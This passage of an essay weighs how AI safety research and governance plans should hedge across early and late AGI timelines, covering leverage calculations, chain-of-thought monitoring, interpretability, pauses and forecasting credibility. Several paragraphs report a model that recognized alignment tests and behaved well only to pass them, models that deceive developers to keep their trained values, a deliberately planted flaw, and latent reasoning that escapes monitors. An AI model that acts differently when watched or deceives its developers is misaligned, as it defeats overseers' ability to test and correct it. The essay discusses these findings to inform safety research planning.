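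They disagree with Greenblatt less than their note's title suggests. Both sides think experienced people working directly to prevent takeover should probably focus on early AGI. Greenblatt said the counterargument he found most sympathetic was that a large share of effort should go to improving the future, and that this work has more leverage on longer timelines. He accepted neither claim but was very uncertain about both. The two sides differ over how much of the community's work should aim at trajectory impact, and over what funders should do.

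The 2027 scenario has also become more probable since January, while the time left to affect it has fallen from almost two years to about one. The AI Futures Project considers full automation of AI research likely during 2027. People already working on safety at an AI company may still have a lot of influence over that scenario, but someone who would need a year of training has almost none.

### When will people make the important decisions?

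In June 2026, Trevor Levin proposed a way to include leverage in personal plans. In *Timelines to what?*, an essay for Multiplier, the newsletter of the funder Coefficient Giving, Levin argues that planners need to know when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may be before or after AI reaches any given milestone. People have probably already made some of those decisions. They will make others when AI first becomes able to threaten human survival, and if humanity gets through that period, it will still have to decide how to use the technology.

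Levin largely defers to Greenblatt on when AI will reach each level of ability, but Greenblatt expects the important decisions to come noticeably later than those abilities. In a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed placing roughly 15 percent of "decision importance" before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent after that.

Levin then adjusts for leverage. Like Greenblatt, Levin expects early work to be more neglected and easier to aim, so Levin multiplies the share before 2029 by 3 and the share after 2036 by 1/3, leaving the years between unchanged. The four shares become 45, 25, 20 and 13.3. Rescaled to total 100 percent, they are about 44 percent before 2029, 24 percent in 2029–2032, 19 percent in 2033–2036 and 13 percent later. Levin calls the result a DIAL distribution, for "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage".

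The adjustment nearly triples the early share, but there is little evidence for it. The multipliers come from the median answers to a slightly different question, in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. Levin says they are "quite possibly" totally wrong, but thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as those for smaller ones.

Levin gives the example of someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make each later year of work 40 percent more effective until the end of 2036, and no difference after that. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the person could work for seven years without the degree, or for five years with it at 1.4 times the effect, which is equally good. With a distribution of arrival dates instead of a single one, the degree is slightly better.

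With Greenblatt's decision importance, the degree has a clearer lead. Going straight to work covers all 60 points of importance before 2037, while the degree misses the first 15 and multiplies the other 45 by 1.4, for a total of 63. After the leverage adjustment, however, the first two years count for 45 points instead of 15, so going straight to work scores 90 and the degree still scores 63. Levin compares going straight to work to turning up at a fire at once with a weaker hose.

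The table repeats the calculation with other multipliers.

| Multipliers before 2029, in 2029–2036 and after | Weight before 2029 | Score without the degree | Score with the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1/5 | 59% | 120 | 63 |
| 3, 1, 1/3 (Levin's) | 44% | 90 | 63 |
| 1.5, 1, 2/3 | 24% | 67.5 | 63 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 60 | 63 |
| 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 10% | 52.5 | 63 |
| 1/3, 1, 3 | 3% | 50 | 63 |

The weight before 2029 ranges from 3 to 59 percent, although every row uses the same view of when the important decisions will happen. The row with multipliers of 1/2 on both sides resembles Taylor and MacAskill's view that money for preventing takeover does the most good on medium timelines. An expert who could start direct work tomorrow would be closer to the top of the table. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore have good reasons to use different rows.

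The two options score equally when leverage before 2029 is 1.2 times what it is in 2029–2036. To decide about the degree, the student therefore only needs to know whether early leverage is above that threshold, not whether it is three or five times as high. The multiplier for the years after 2036 makes no difference, because the degree no longer matters by then. At Levin's multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness for the options to score equally.

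The calculation also leaves out the effects of work on decisions made in later periods. A policy proposal written in 2028, for example, could shape a law passed in 2031. Counting these effects would favor going straight to work. But a student with no experience may have little influence over decisions in 2027 and 2028, however important they are. The example assumes that the student's effectiveness without the degree stays the same, which is generous to someone in a first policy job. Levin, who is on leave from a master's program and will probably not return, doesn't conclude that nobody should get a master's degree. The degree would still be useful if AGI didn't come early, whereas research aimed at distant AGI depends on guesses about what AI will look like by then.

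Greenblatt's estimate of 15 percent for decisions before 2029 also predates the November forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The decision whether to pause would be among the most important, and on that view it is due in 2027. If the share of importance before 2029 doubled to 30 percent and the later shares shrank in proportion, Levin's multipliers would give the early period about 65 percent of the weight. The degree would then score lower, 52 to 67, even if leverage were the same in every period. To choose the degree for its impact, the student would have to believe that work before 2029 has less than half the leverage of work in the eight years after.

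## Which research is useful whether AGI comes early or late?

A safety project aimed at early AGI may lose much of its value if AGI comes late. A project's transfer is the share of its value that remains when the timing changes. In the invented example, the emergency plan (A) is worth 10 if AGI comes soon and 0.5 if it comes late, so its transfer is 5 percent. The general monitoring method (B) is worth 4 if AGI comes soon and 3 if it comes late, so its transfer is 75 percent. Which timeline forecast is right matters less when more safety research resembles B.

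Ryan Greenblatt thinks a lot of research is useful in both cases. He expects work aimed at early AGI to transfer fairly well and do little harm if AGI comes late, but he thinks work aimed at late AGI tends to be less useful if AGI comes early. He didn't say which projects he had in mind. Forethought gives one reason to agree with him: people who work on urgent problems now form a research community that could turn to other problems if AGI took longer.

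That reason also favors long-term research, which trains people too. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and its account of the change, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reports that members' skills carried over well to more urgent problems. Researchers can evidently adapt in either direction, but their results may not stay useful for as long as their skills do.

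### Plans that depend on how companies build AI

Google DeepMind prefers "anytime" safety measures because of a trade-off described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time, while cruder, more experimental ones would be available sooner. Because it is uncertain when AGI will arrive, the paper concentrates on measures that developers can easily add to their current training process.

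This choice assumes that companies will keep building AI in roughly the same way, by scaling up computing power and data, using them for learning and search, and improving the algorithms. The paper considers two ways this assumption could fail. If progress stalls, much of the research becomes less relevant, but so do the risks it addresses. If a new approach replaces the current one, many of the plans will no longer fit, and DeepMind will have to rethink its strategy.

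The paper argues that current methods are unlikely to be replaced soon, because companies have invested heavily in hardware and staff suited to them and no rival approach shows similar promise. But it examines the evidence for continued progress only up to 2030, so its argument is much stronger if AGI arrives in three years than if it arrives in twenty.

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) makes an argument very close to Nanda's, but assumes less time. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, imagines a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. Hobbhahn argues that even people whose median estimate for AGI is later should give such a scenario more than a 10 percent chance, so there should be a plan for it.

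Hobbhahn's plan assumes no major breakthroughs in safety research and no change in the core design of AI. Its top priorities include protecting models from theft, keeping their reasoning readable, monitoring it closely and building better tests. Improved alignment training and interpretability come second. He wants fundamental research to continue but considers it too risky to rely on working out the fundamentals first.

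Both plans could go out of date if AI changes, whenever that happens. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a new approach replaces the current one. Methods that depend on the current approach then have an 86 percent chance of still applying in three years and a 36 percent chance in twenty. At a 10 percent yearly chance, these fall to 73 and 12 percent. Some kinds of research depend on the current approach more than others.

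| Research | Use if AGI comes in three years | Use if AGI comes in twenty years | What could make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring current models | Developers can apply it to the first AGI | Mostly methods and experienced staff | Models that recognize tests, or reasoning that people can't read |
| Interpretability | Checks on particular behaviors | Possibly a general understanding of neural networks | AI that computes in a very different way |
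| Training methods for alignment | They shape how the first AGI behaves | General ways to supervise an AI that learns | AI that doesn't learn from human writing or feedback |
| Basic theory of agents | Questions for AI researchers to continue | Possibly results that hold for any design | Errors in the theory, or AI that does better starting afresh |

### Testing and monitoring current models

Many advanced models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have another model read it and flag signs of deception or misuse. If AGI comes in three years, this monitoring may be among the best safeguards available. Hobbhahn thinks companies should be willing to pay twice as much to run a model, and up to five times as much for high-stakes uses, if that makes the reasoning easier to understand.

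A different model design could make this kind of monitoring impossible. Some experimental models work through intermediate steps using lists of numbers instead of words, which is more efficient. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) observes that these models have no reasoning trace that people can read directly. In January 2025, Hobbhahn asked companies to give such designs low priority, but researchers have continued to develop them.

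Probes, the statistical tests that Nanda's team uses to detect harmful requests, could remain useful after the readable text is gone. The same paper cites a 2026 experiment in which a probe detected misaligned reasoning in a model of this kind even though the model's answers looked harmless. The experiment used a model with a deliberately planted flaw, so the result doesn't show that probes would find a problem that arose naturally.

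*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind paper that Nanda helped advise, reports a broader test of whether current methods still work on a new model design. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens (words or parts of words) and repeatedly revises the whole block, rather than writing one word after another. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position in the block, a list of numbers that people can't read.

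If those numbers count as unreadable, DiffusionGemma can do up to 28.6 times as much step-by-step computation between readable points as Gemma 4, the conventional model with the most similar design. The researchers then restricted the numbers so that they carried information only about tokens the model considered at least 3 percent likely. The model scored just as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. The remaining tokens were mostly guesses about the final text at or near the same position, so people could interpret them. Counting them as readable lowers the ratio to 1.1.

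The researchers also adapted monitoring tests that others had developed for conventional models, and found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. This is good evidence that monitoring can still work after a moderate change in design. It is weaker evidence about a large change, because DiffusionGemma shares most of its architecture with Gemma 4, and a feature of its design keeps the hidden numbers close to those that represent ordinary tokens. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or much more training that rewards only final results, could make a model far harder to understand.

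Tests can also stop working without any change in design. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehavior unexpectedly fell to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this recognition by adjusting the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

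Those tests needed repair by 2025, so building them for an AGI in 2046 would have wasted most of the effort. Knowledge of how tests fail and how to fix them is more likely to stay useful. Testing current models can still be worthwhile if AGI comes late, but mainly because it prevents harm in the meantime and gives people that knowledge.

### Interpretability

Nanda's team wants its research to pay off within about ten years. It particularly values results in the next two to five years, because it considers AGI plausible in that period and thinks those scenarios are the most important to influence. But the team says it would want to test its progress often even if AGI were 20 years away, because research with quick feedback advances faster.

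The team spent much of 2024, for example, on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features in the hope that people can say what each one represents. It measured its progress largely by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate the tools had to be before they became useful.

The team learned more by trying practical tasks. It had expected probes built from these features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. The tools were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as whether a model recognizes a particular person or place. They did no better than a much simpler method at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. Researchers with short or long timelines could draw the same lesson about trying practical tasks early, because the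 feedback would have saved time for both.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends that bet. It points to progress in finding simpler circuits, the parts of a network that together perform a particular computation, and argues that understanding how a model works makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that nobody can stop AI progress, but people can change the order in which they build things. This suggests a reason for urgency, because a full understanding of neural networks would be much more valuable before AGI than after it.

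Expectations of early AGI may still discourage this work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of pragmatic interpretability, admits that a slow attempt to understand neural networks is hard to sell when timelines are short. If funders judge every project by what it can do for current models, they may reject research that would become useful only after several more discoveries. Nanda's team would reply that long-term progress usually comes in shorter steps that researchers can test.

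Some basic findings stay useful when AI designs change. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and predict that it will continue in the same way. Their discovery helped researchers build better state space models, which process sequences differently from the transformers behind most current language models. The immediate benefit was more capable AI, so durable knowledge about neural networks may bring AGI closer as well as make it safer.

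### Training methods for alignment

Developers usually align a model by training it on judgments of its behavior. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. Improvements to this process could directly affect the first AGI if it comes in three years. Hobbhahn thinks such methods have worked better than seemed likely around 2020, though some models would deceive their developers to keep the values this training gave them.

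The history of training AI with human feedback suggests that a general training method can stay useful through big changes in AI. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human feedback in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. It later became a standard way to train chatbots, which work very differently.

More specialized methods may be less durable. Nanda's team supervised a project on training data in which every example contained a misleading cue. The researchers stopped a model from learning the cue, without changing the data, by blocking the parts of its internal activity that represented unwanted concepts. The method could help a company whose training data has a flaw it can't remove. But it depends on finding those concepts inside the model, so it might not work on AI that represents information differently.

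DeepMind's preferred approach, amplified oversight, uses AI to help people judge the work of systems more capable than they are. It could still work if other systems replace today's language models, as long as the new systems also learn from judgments of their actions. It would help little with emulated human brains, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions as one alternative to current AI.

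Current methods also benefit because models learn about human values from human writing before alignment training begins. Forethought thinks it would probably be much harder to teach those values to an AI that had only learned to win strategy games like StarCraft. If the first AGI were trained that way, researchers' best methods might depend on knowledge it didn't have.

DeepMind expects aligned AI systems to help align their more capable successors, and to do it better than people would. Training methods that work in 2029 might therefore also affect AI long afterwards, even if nobody used them again. But this requires the first systems to be aligned well enough to try their best at the task.

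### Research that takes decades

Agent foundations is the study of goals, beliefs and decisions in any agent, whatever its design. It includes decision theory, which is about what it means to choose well. Useful results might apply to an AGI built in 2046 with techniques nobody has thought of yet, but human researchers have almost no hope of turning the theory into practical safety methods within three years.

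Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defends research on this timescale in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He thinks AGI probably requires several major ideas about intelligence, some of which build on others, so adding researchers and computing power won't speed it up much. He gave AGI a 3 to 10 percent chance within 10 to 15 years and put his median at about 2075. He also doubted that language models could form new concepts as people do. The AI proofs of 2026 have made that doubt much harder to sustain. They also make his 3 to 10 percent estimate look too low.

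Benson-Tilsen's case for slow research rests both on those numbers and on his belief that nobody will solve alignment within five years and that everyone will die if AGI comes that soon. He therefore advises people who can't help in that case to work on something that could help in 20 or 50 years. Someone who instead thinks current safety work could prevent a near-term disaster has much more reason to join it.

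His argument about funding applies even if the shared forecast is correct. Suppose ten funders each have $10 million and all think there is a 70 percent chance that AGI arrives within ten years. If each pays for the projects that look best on that forecast, projects that assume early AGI may receive all $100 million, despite the 30 percent chance that AGI comes later. The last few million would probably do more good on neglected long-term projects. When all the money goes elsewhere, researchers stop proposing long-term projects because they don't expect funding, and funders see few good ones to support.

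Benson-Tilsen's favorite is research to increase human intelligence. He reasons that if alignment is too hard for people today but enhanced people could solve it, having them a year sooner would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. A half-finished program would do very little, though, if AGI came as early as 2029.

DeepMind has a reason to postpone some long-term work, because safeguards are much easier to design once people know how a dangerous ability will arise, and later evidence may show that a particular worry was unfounded. Postponing works only if AI progresses without sudden jumps and researchers have time to respond. If alignment needs a long series of insights that build on each other, a field that starts late can't catch up just by hiring more people. Forethought also warns that some work for long timelines becomes less valuable if people put it off.

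### Can AI researchers finish the work?

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that slow theoretical research is valuable even if AGI is certain to come soon. AI may soon be able to do alignment research, and people will need to tell it what to work on. They can give better instructions for research they have already partly developed. Otherwise, they must rely more on the AI's judgment. An unfinished theory could therefore be a useful starting point, even if people alone would have needed decades to complete it.

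Hobbhahn had considered a similar idea a few months earlier. If timelines are short, it might make sense for researchers to write 100 project proposals for AI to carry out instead of doing many experiments themselves. Hobbhahn hadn't worked through the idea and acknowledged that the objections might be overwhelming.

The same proofs have strengthened Nesov's assumption that AI can continue theoretical work. But AI still does best on work that is easy to check. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt wrote that he expected much stronger short-term performance on large software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about agents follows from its definitions, but not that those definitions describe the AI people are worried about.

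This gives people a more specific job than developing theory in general. They could focus on choosing the right definitions and finding ways to recognize a successful answer, and leave long derivations to AI. One reader of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* similarly recommended prioritizing methods of verifying an approach and evidence about whether it will work. Another suggested delaying engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy.

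People disagreed about whether anyone would run the research. One commenter thought company leaders would decide which projects their AI researchers pursued, and probably wouldn't choose a theory they didn't respect. Another answered that outsiders could use publicly available models. But companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research, or stop releasing their best models because of the danger of misuse. If progress became very fast, even a 90-day delay in access could leave outsiders with much weaker AI.

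The AI must also be trustworthy. With a clear research plan, people rely less on the AI to choose what to study, but they still rely on it to do the work honestly. Nesov's argument therefore gives theorists a reason to support near-term alignment research, because without that research they may have no reliable AI to hand their work to.

The commenter Charbel-Raphaël accepted that some preparation is better than none, but estimated that short timelines still cut the usefulness of long-term research by a factor of about ten. Theory also takes time away from testing current models or improving governance. Nesov's argument shows that unfinished theory can have value, but Charbel-Raphaël doubted that it is the best thing to hand over to AI. Researchers could also leave AI a good set of tests or an unfinished interpretability method. A mistaken theory could even lead AI researchers in the wrong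 direction. Charbel-Raphaël added that theorists have an obvious motive to believe an argument that makes their work important on every timeline.

A rough calculation shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose a year spent testing current models is worth 1 if AGI comes soon, and a year of theory is worth 1 if AGI comes late. Each keeps only part of its value in the other case. The table gives the chance of early AGI above which testing is better.

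| Share of testing's value that survives if AGI is late | Theory keeps nothing if AGI is early | Theory keeps a tenth | Theory keeps half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 51% | 66% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 50% |
| 75% | 20% | 22% | 33% |

The middle column uses Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten. If testing keeps half its value when AGI is late, it is a better choice than theory only for someone who gives early AGI more than a 36 percent chance. Ege Erdil, who gives it about 20 percent, would choose theory, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who gives it over 50 percent, would choose testing. Keeping much of its value when AGI is late makes testing worthwhile for more people, but doesn't by itself make it the best choice for someone who gives early AGI a 10 to 20 percent chance.

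That gap can close if research does more good when AGI comes early. If both kinds of research did three times as much good in that case, Erdil's 20 percent probability of early AGI would carry a weight of 43 percent, enough for him to choose testing as well. He would choose theory again if he thought AI researchers could recover half its value, because the threshold for choosing testing would then be 50 percent, above his 43 percent.

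## Do policy and public warnings need different plans for early and late arrival?

AI governance, the effort to shape AI through laws, institutions and company rules, is the hardest case for the claim that the same actions suit short and long timelines. Policy proposals need support from whoever is in office, so they depend more on timing than research results, which can go unused for years and still help later.

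One of titotal's critics, who works on AI governance, doubts that any policy plan is good for both short and long timelines, arguing that what politicians might accept in the next two to five years is radically different from what they might accept over two to five decades. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state policy or ally with the current administration as soon as possible, while someone who expects it in 30 years might build expertise in industry or at a federal institution, or do research that will be useful later. Trying to do some of each will probably go badly in both futures. Economists call it a corner solution when the best choice is to put everything into one option instead of mixing them.

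Suppose an early plan is worth 10 if AGI comes soon and nothing if it comes late, and the reverse is true of a late plan. Splitting the effort is worth only 3 in either case, because half the effort isn't enough to pass a law or train an expert. If the chance of early AGI is 50 percent, each full plan has an expected value of 5, and at any other chance one of them has a higher expected value. Splitting therefore appeals only to someone who would accept a lower expected value to avoid ending up with nothing.

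A community can hedge better by having half its members follow the early plan and half the late one, which gives an average value per person of 5 whenever AGI comes. But policy advocates can interfere with each other's work more than researchers do. Someone who allies closely with one administration may make the next one distrust colleagues who are trying to build a neutral institution.

Some policies also help on one timeline and do harm on the other. Toby Ord's example is the US controls on selling advanced chips to China. If AGI comes in 2028, the controls may have preserved an American lead when it mattered. If it comes in 2035, they may have given China 13 years and a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Ord says White House officials considered this danger when drafting the controls, but were focused on shorter timelines. Weak controls might be the worst choice, since they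 could push China to make its own chips without slowing it much.

titotal's critic concludes that if there is no good compromise, even rough evidence about dates is valuable, but concedes that in governance it may be worse to overreact to short timelines than to underreact. Which is worse depends on how much legitimacy people lose when they are wrong.

### A plan from 2022

At the end of 2022, Siméon Campos, who works on AI safety and governance, tried to work out which strategies suit which timelines. He was responding to the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had made much the same claim as Nanda, that the right actions mostly don't depend on timelines. Campos disagreed for timelines that differ by more than a couple of years, and used 2030 as his dividing line.

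| Strategy | Suits AGI arriving | Campos's confidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a security mindset in AI companies | Before 2030 | 85% | Still applies, but to a different list of companies |
| Recruit senior researchers and highly motivated young people | Before 2030 | 80% | Too slow for anyone who needs years of training, if AGI comes in 2027 |
| Avoid publicizing the risk to the general public | Before 2030 | 60% | No longer applies, because governments know about AGI |
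| Build the AI safety community in general | After 2030 | 90% | Still applies |
| Build a safety community in China | After 2030 | 80% | Matters on short timelines too |
| Coordinate with national governments | After 2030 | 65% | Matters on short timelines too |

The percentages are Campos's confidence that each strategy is more promising on one side of 2030 than on the other. As one reader complained, they don't show how much more promising it is, which a planner with a limited budget would need to know.

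Campos's assumption about governments has held up worst. He was 70 percent confident that national policy would have no strong positive effect before 2030, because advocates would first have to change public opinion, which would probably take more than seven years. But in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used existing export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Lawfare describes the resulting arrangement in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The episode shows that officials can act within weeks when they already have the legal power, though it doesn't show that anyone became safer. A plan for early AGI can therefore focus on the people who hold those powers and skip the slow work of passing a new law.

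In 2022, a reader objected that governments would never ignore a technology this powerful. The reader compared AI to cyber weapons, which private companies often develop but states fund and direct. Campos replied that he saw governments mainly as a danger, because their money would probably speed up AI.

Campos advised avoiding publicity because of that worry. It is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful, so a warning could persuade a government to join the race. But he limited the advice to a time when governments knew little about AGI, and by that standard it no longer applies.

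He also thought OpenAI or DeepMind would be most likely to build an early AGI and didn't mention Anthropic, the company whose acceleration prompted the November 2026 forecasts. He treated China mainly as a concern after 2030, giving it a 35 percent chance of catching up with Western companies by 2035. Lifland and colleagues now think that if an American company trains an AI that can automate AI research in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. China would then matter even on the shortest timelines, whether or not its own companies had caught up.

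### Would a pause suit any timeline?

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, thinks a good policy can suit both early and late arrival. Her group protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in developing frontier models, the most capable AI systems, until it is safe to continue. Elmore argues that people have known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe is too high, so calling for a pause makes sense whether AI improves faster or slower than forecasters expect.

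Elmore is right that campaigners needn't change their demand with every forecast, but how much a pause achieves depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, each doubling of safety work adds about the same chance of success. Suppose researchers do the same amount of work each year, starting now. If AGI would otherwise arrive in one year, a three-year pause gives them four years instead of one, which is two doublings. If it would arrive in 25 years, the pause gives them 28, which is about a sixth of a doubling. The pause therefore adds about twelve times as much chance of success in the first case. Counting work already done would narrow the gap but not close it.

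In both cases, the pause delays any benefits of better AI by three years. If the harm from that delay equals the benefit of half a doubling of safety work, the pause is justified for anyone who gives the early case more than an 18 percent chance. If the harm equals the benefit of a full doubling, the threshold rises to 46 percent. The pause is justified on every timeline only if the harm is less than the benefit of about a sixth of a doubling.

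PauseAI also wants the pause to last more than three years if safety requires it. If AGI is decades away, the pause could last for decades, because researchers can't show that a kind of AI is safe before anyone knows how it will work. The pause would also block harmless improvements during that time.

A pause that long would be hard to maintain. Suppose a treaty limits the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and each year better algorithms halve the power needed to reach a given level of ability. To hold ability constant, governments would have to lower the limit to about a thousandth of the original after ten years and a millionth after twenty. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller computers. The United States will also hold five presidential elections by 2046. If each winner had an 80 percent chance of keeping the pause, the pause would have about a one in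 three chance of surviving all five.

Rival countries would have to stop too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games between competitors. Adding dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or misalignment, can create conditions for cooperation in the model. Governments that think those dangers are decades away would presumably have less reason to cooperate now.

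Lifland and colleagues explicitly tie their case for a pause to timing. If AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, they write, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development. They would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because companies are not on track to align such a system. They had already published a proposal for US regulation by August, when they still forecast a later arrival, so the November evidence seems to have made them more urgent about regulation they already supported.

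Elmore and the AI Futures Project can both support an emergency pause today. If 2035 came without AGI, the project's argument for a pause would be much weaker, while Elmore's might be unchanged. A law could reduce this conflict by requiring a pause only after AI passed a stated test, such as doing most of a company's research. The law would impose little burden while AI was far from passing, but it would work only if the government found out quickly when an AI passed.

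### Rules that both sides support

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), people with opposing forecasts looked for policies they could all accept. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expected it to change the economy gradually, as earlier inventions did.

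Kapoor and his co-authors nevertheless agreed that AI should not control critical systems on its own or improve itself without monitoring. They also wanted developers to be transparent, independent auditors to check their work, and governments to build the capacity to track AI. This is good evidence that some governance work is worthwhile on both timelines, since both sides supported it without giving up their forecasts.

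The details still depend on timing, as they do for three of the most commonly proposed rules.

| Rule | Benefit if AGI comes late | What it must include to help if AGI comes soon |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency about models and safety plans | Customers and researchers can check companies' claims | Models that a company uses internally and hasn't released |
| Incident reporting | Regulators learn which faults recur and write better standards | Deadlines of days, and officials with the power to respond |
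| Independent testing | Testers catch ordinary faults before the public meets them | Access before a company puts a model to work on its own research |

A rule that covers only released products could work well if AGI arrives late but miss an early AGI entirely, because a company might use that AGI for months to build a successor before selling it. A rule that takes effect in 2029 would also come too late for an AGI built in 2027. People who all support "auditing" may therefore disagree about which bill to pass. Kapoor and Narayanan devote part of their newsletter's guide, *AI as Normal Technology*, to why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find.

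Transparency can also narrow the disagreement about dates. One method behind the November forecasts extrapolates Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research and development AI had automated. This method puts full automation of AI research in late 2027. If every large developer had to publish such figures, governments wouldn't have to rely on one company's willingness to share them.

Researchers at RAND have looked for national strategies that are similarly robust. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six possible strategies and end with several "no-regret steps" that could be the foundation of a comprehensive strategy. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a later RAND proposal called Freedom of Action, under which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open. The government would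 develop ways to verify international agreements, learn who has large amounts of computing power, train regulators and prepare emergency plans.

Some of these preparations would make a pause possible without committing anyone to it, which is attractive when the arrival date is uncertain. But if AI is about to automate AI research, a government that spends the next two years building the ability to pause will have it too late.

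Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AGI takes. They don't try to win the AGI race or slow it. Their strategy could suit both early and late AGI, but it would offer little comfort to someone who expects a misaligned AI to overcome any defense.

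### When a warning seems to have failed

People who warn that AGI may come soon could lose their audience if it doesn't. They began to lose it in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. Many had expected the model to be a big step toward AGI and were disappointed. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the Trump administration's "AI czar", said "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sacks argued that these narratives assumed one leading model would suddenly race ahead to AGI, whereas several companies were competing vigorously.

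Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Garrison Lovely quoted him in a late-2025 article for MIT Technology Review, which Lovely introduced in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Lovely interviewed 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it, and found them still committed, though most had lengthened their timelines slightly over the previous year. AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish said "Thank God we have more time", but Kokotajlo thought AI policy was getting worse. Both reactions make sense, because a later arrival gives politicians more time to prepare but also makes preparing less urgent.

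*AI 2027* depicted AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, although its authors' median dates were later. When one of them publicly moved his forecast to a later date, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that "we have been building our world around a fantasy". Marcus also reported that Krishnan, a senior official, was furious at having been misled. The forecasters had lost credibility with Krishnan before 2027 began and before anything had proved the early forecasts wrong, partly because they had revised a forecast in public.

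Later evidence made the scenario look more accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised the figure to about 75 percent. In November they and their colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Calling the scenario "proven wrong" therefore looks premature, though these findings don't show that all of it is right.

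Officials had begun to sound different by then. In September 2026, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance…*, reported on a survey in which dozens of current and former US officials put the chance of people losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half the respondents worked or had worked for the Defense Department. President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" that month, according to the Associated Press, but announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October. In early November, Reuters reported, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The tone had therefore changed more than the policy. Much of the change came before the November 10 forecasts, so they can't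 have caused that part of it.

The damage to the warnings' credibility in 2025 seems to have been temporary, at least in Washington, but that was after AI's rapid progress in 2026 led people there to reconsider the warnings. If AGI is decades away, there may be no similar progress to restore credibility, and the people who gave the warnings will have lost it when they need it most, for the slow work of building institutions.

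Even a forecaster who gives correct probabilities will often seem wrong. Suppose an organization announces every three years that AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in the next three, and the figure is correct each time. There is a 51 percent chance that AGI will not arrive in the nine years covered by the first three warnings, and by then many listeners will have stopped paying attention.

Careful wording can't prevent every misunderstanding. In an online debate about public communication, one person argued that listeners drop words like "probably", so it was better for them to hear that AGI is near than that it isn't. Another replied that the most important listeners can tell the difference, and that false certainty would put them off. Stating the uncertainty is more honest, and safer if AGI comes late, but it didn't prevent the confusion over the title of *AI 2027*.

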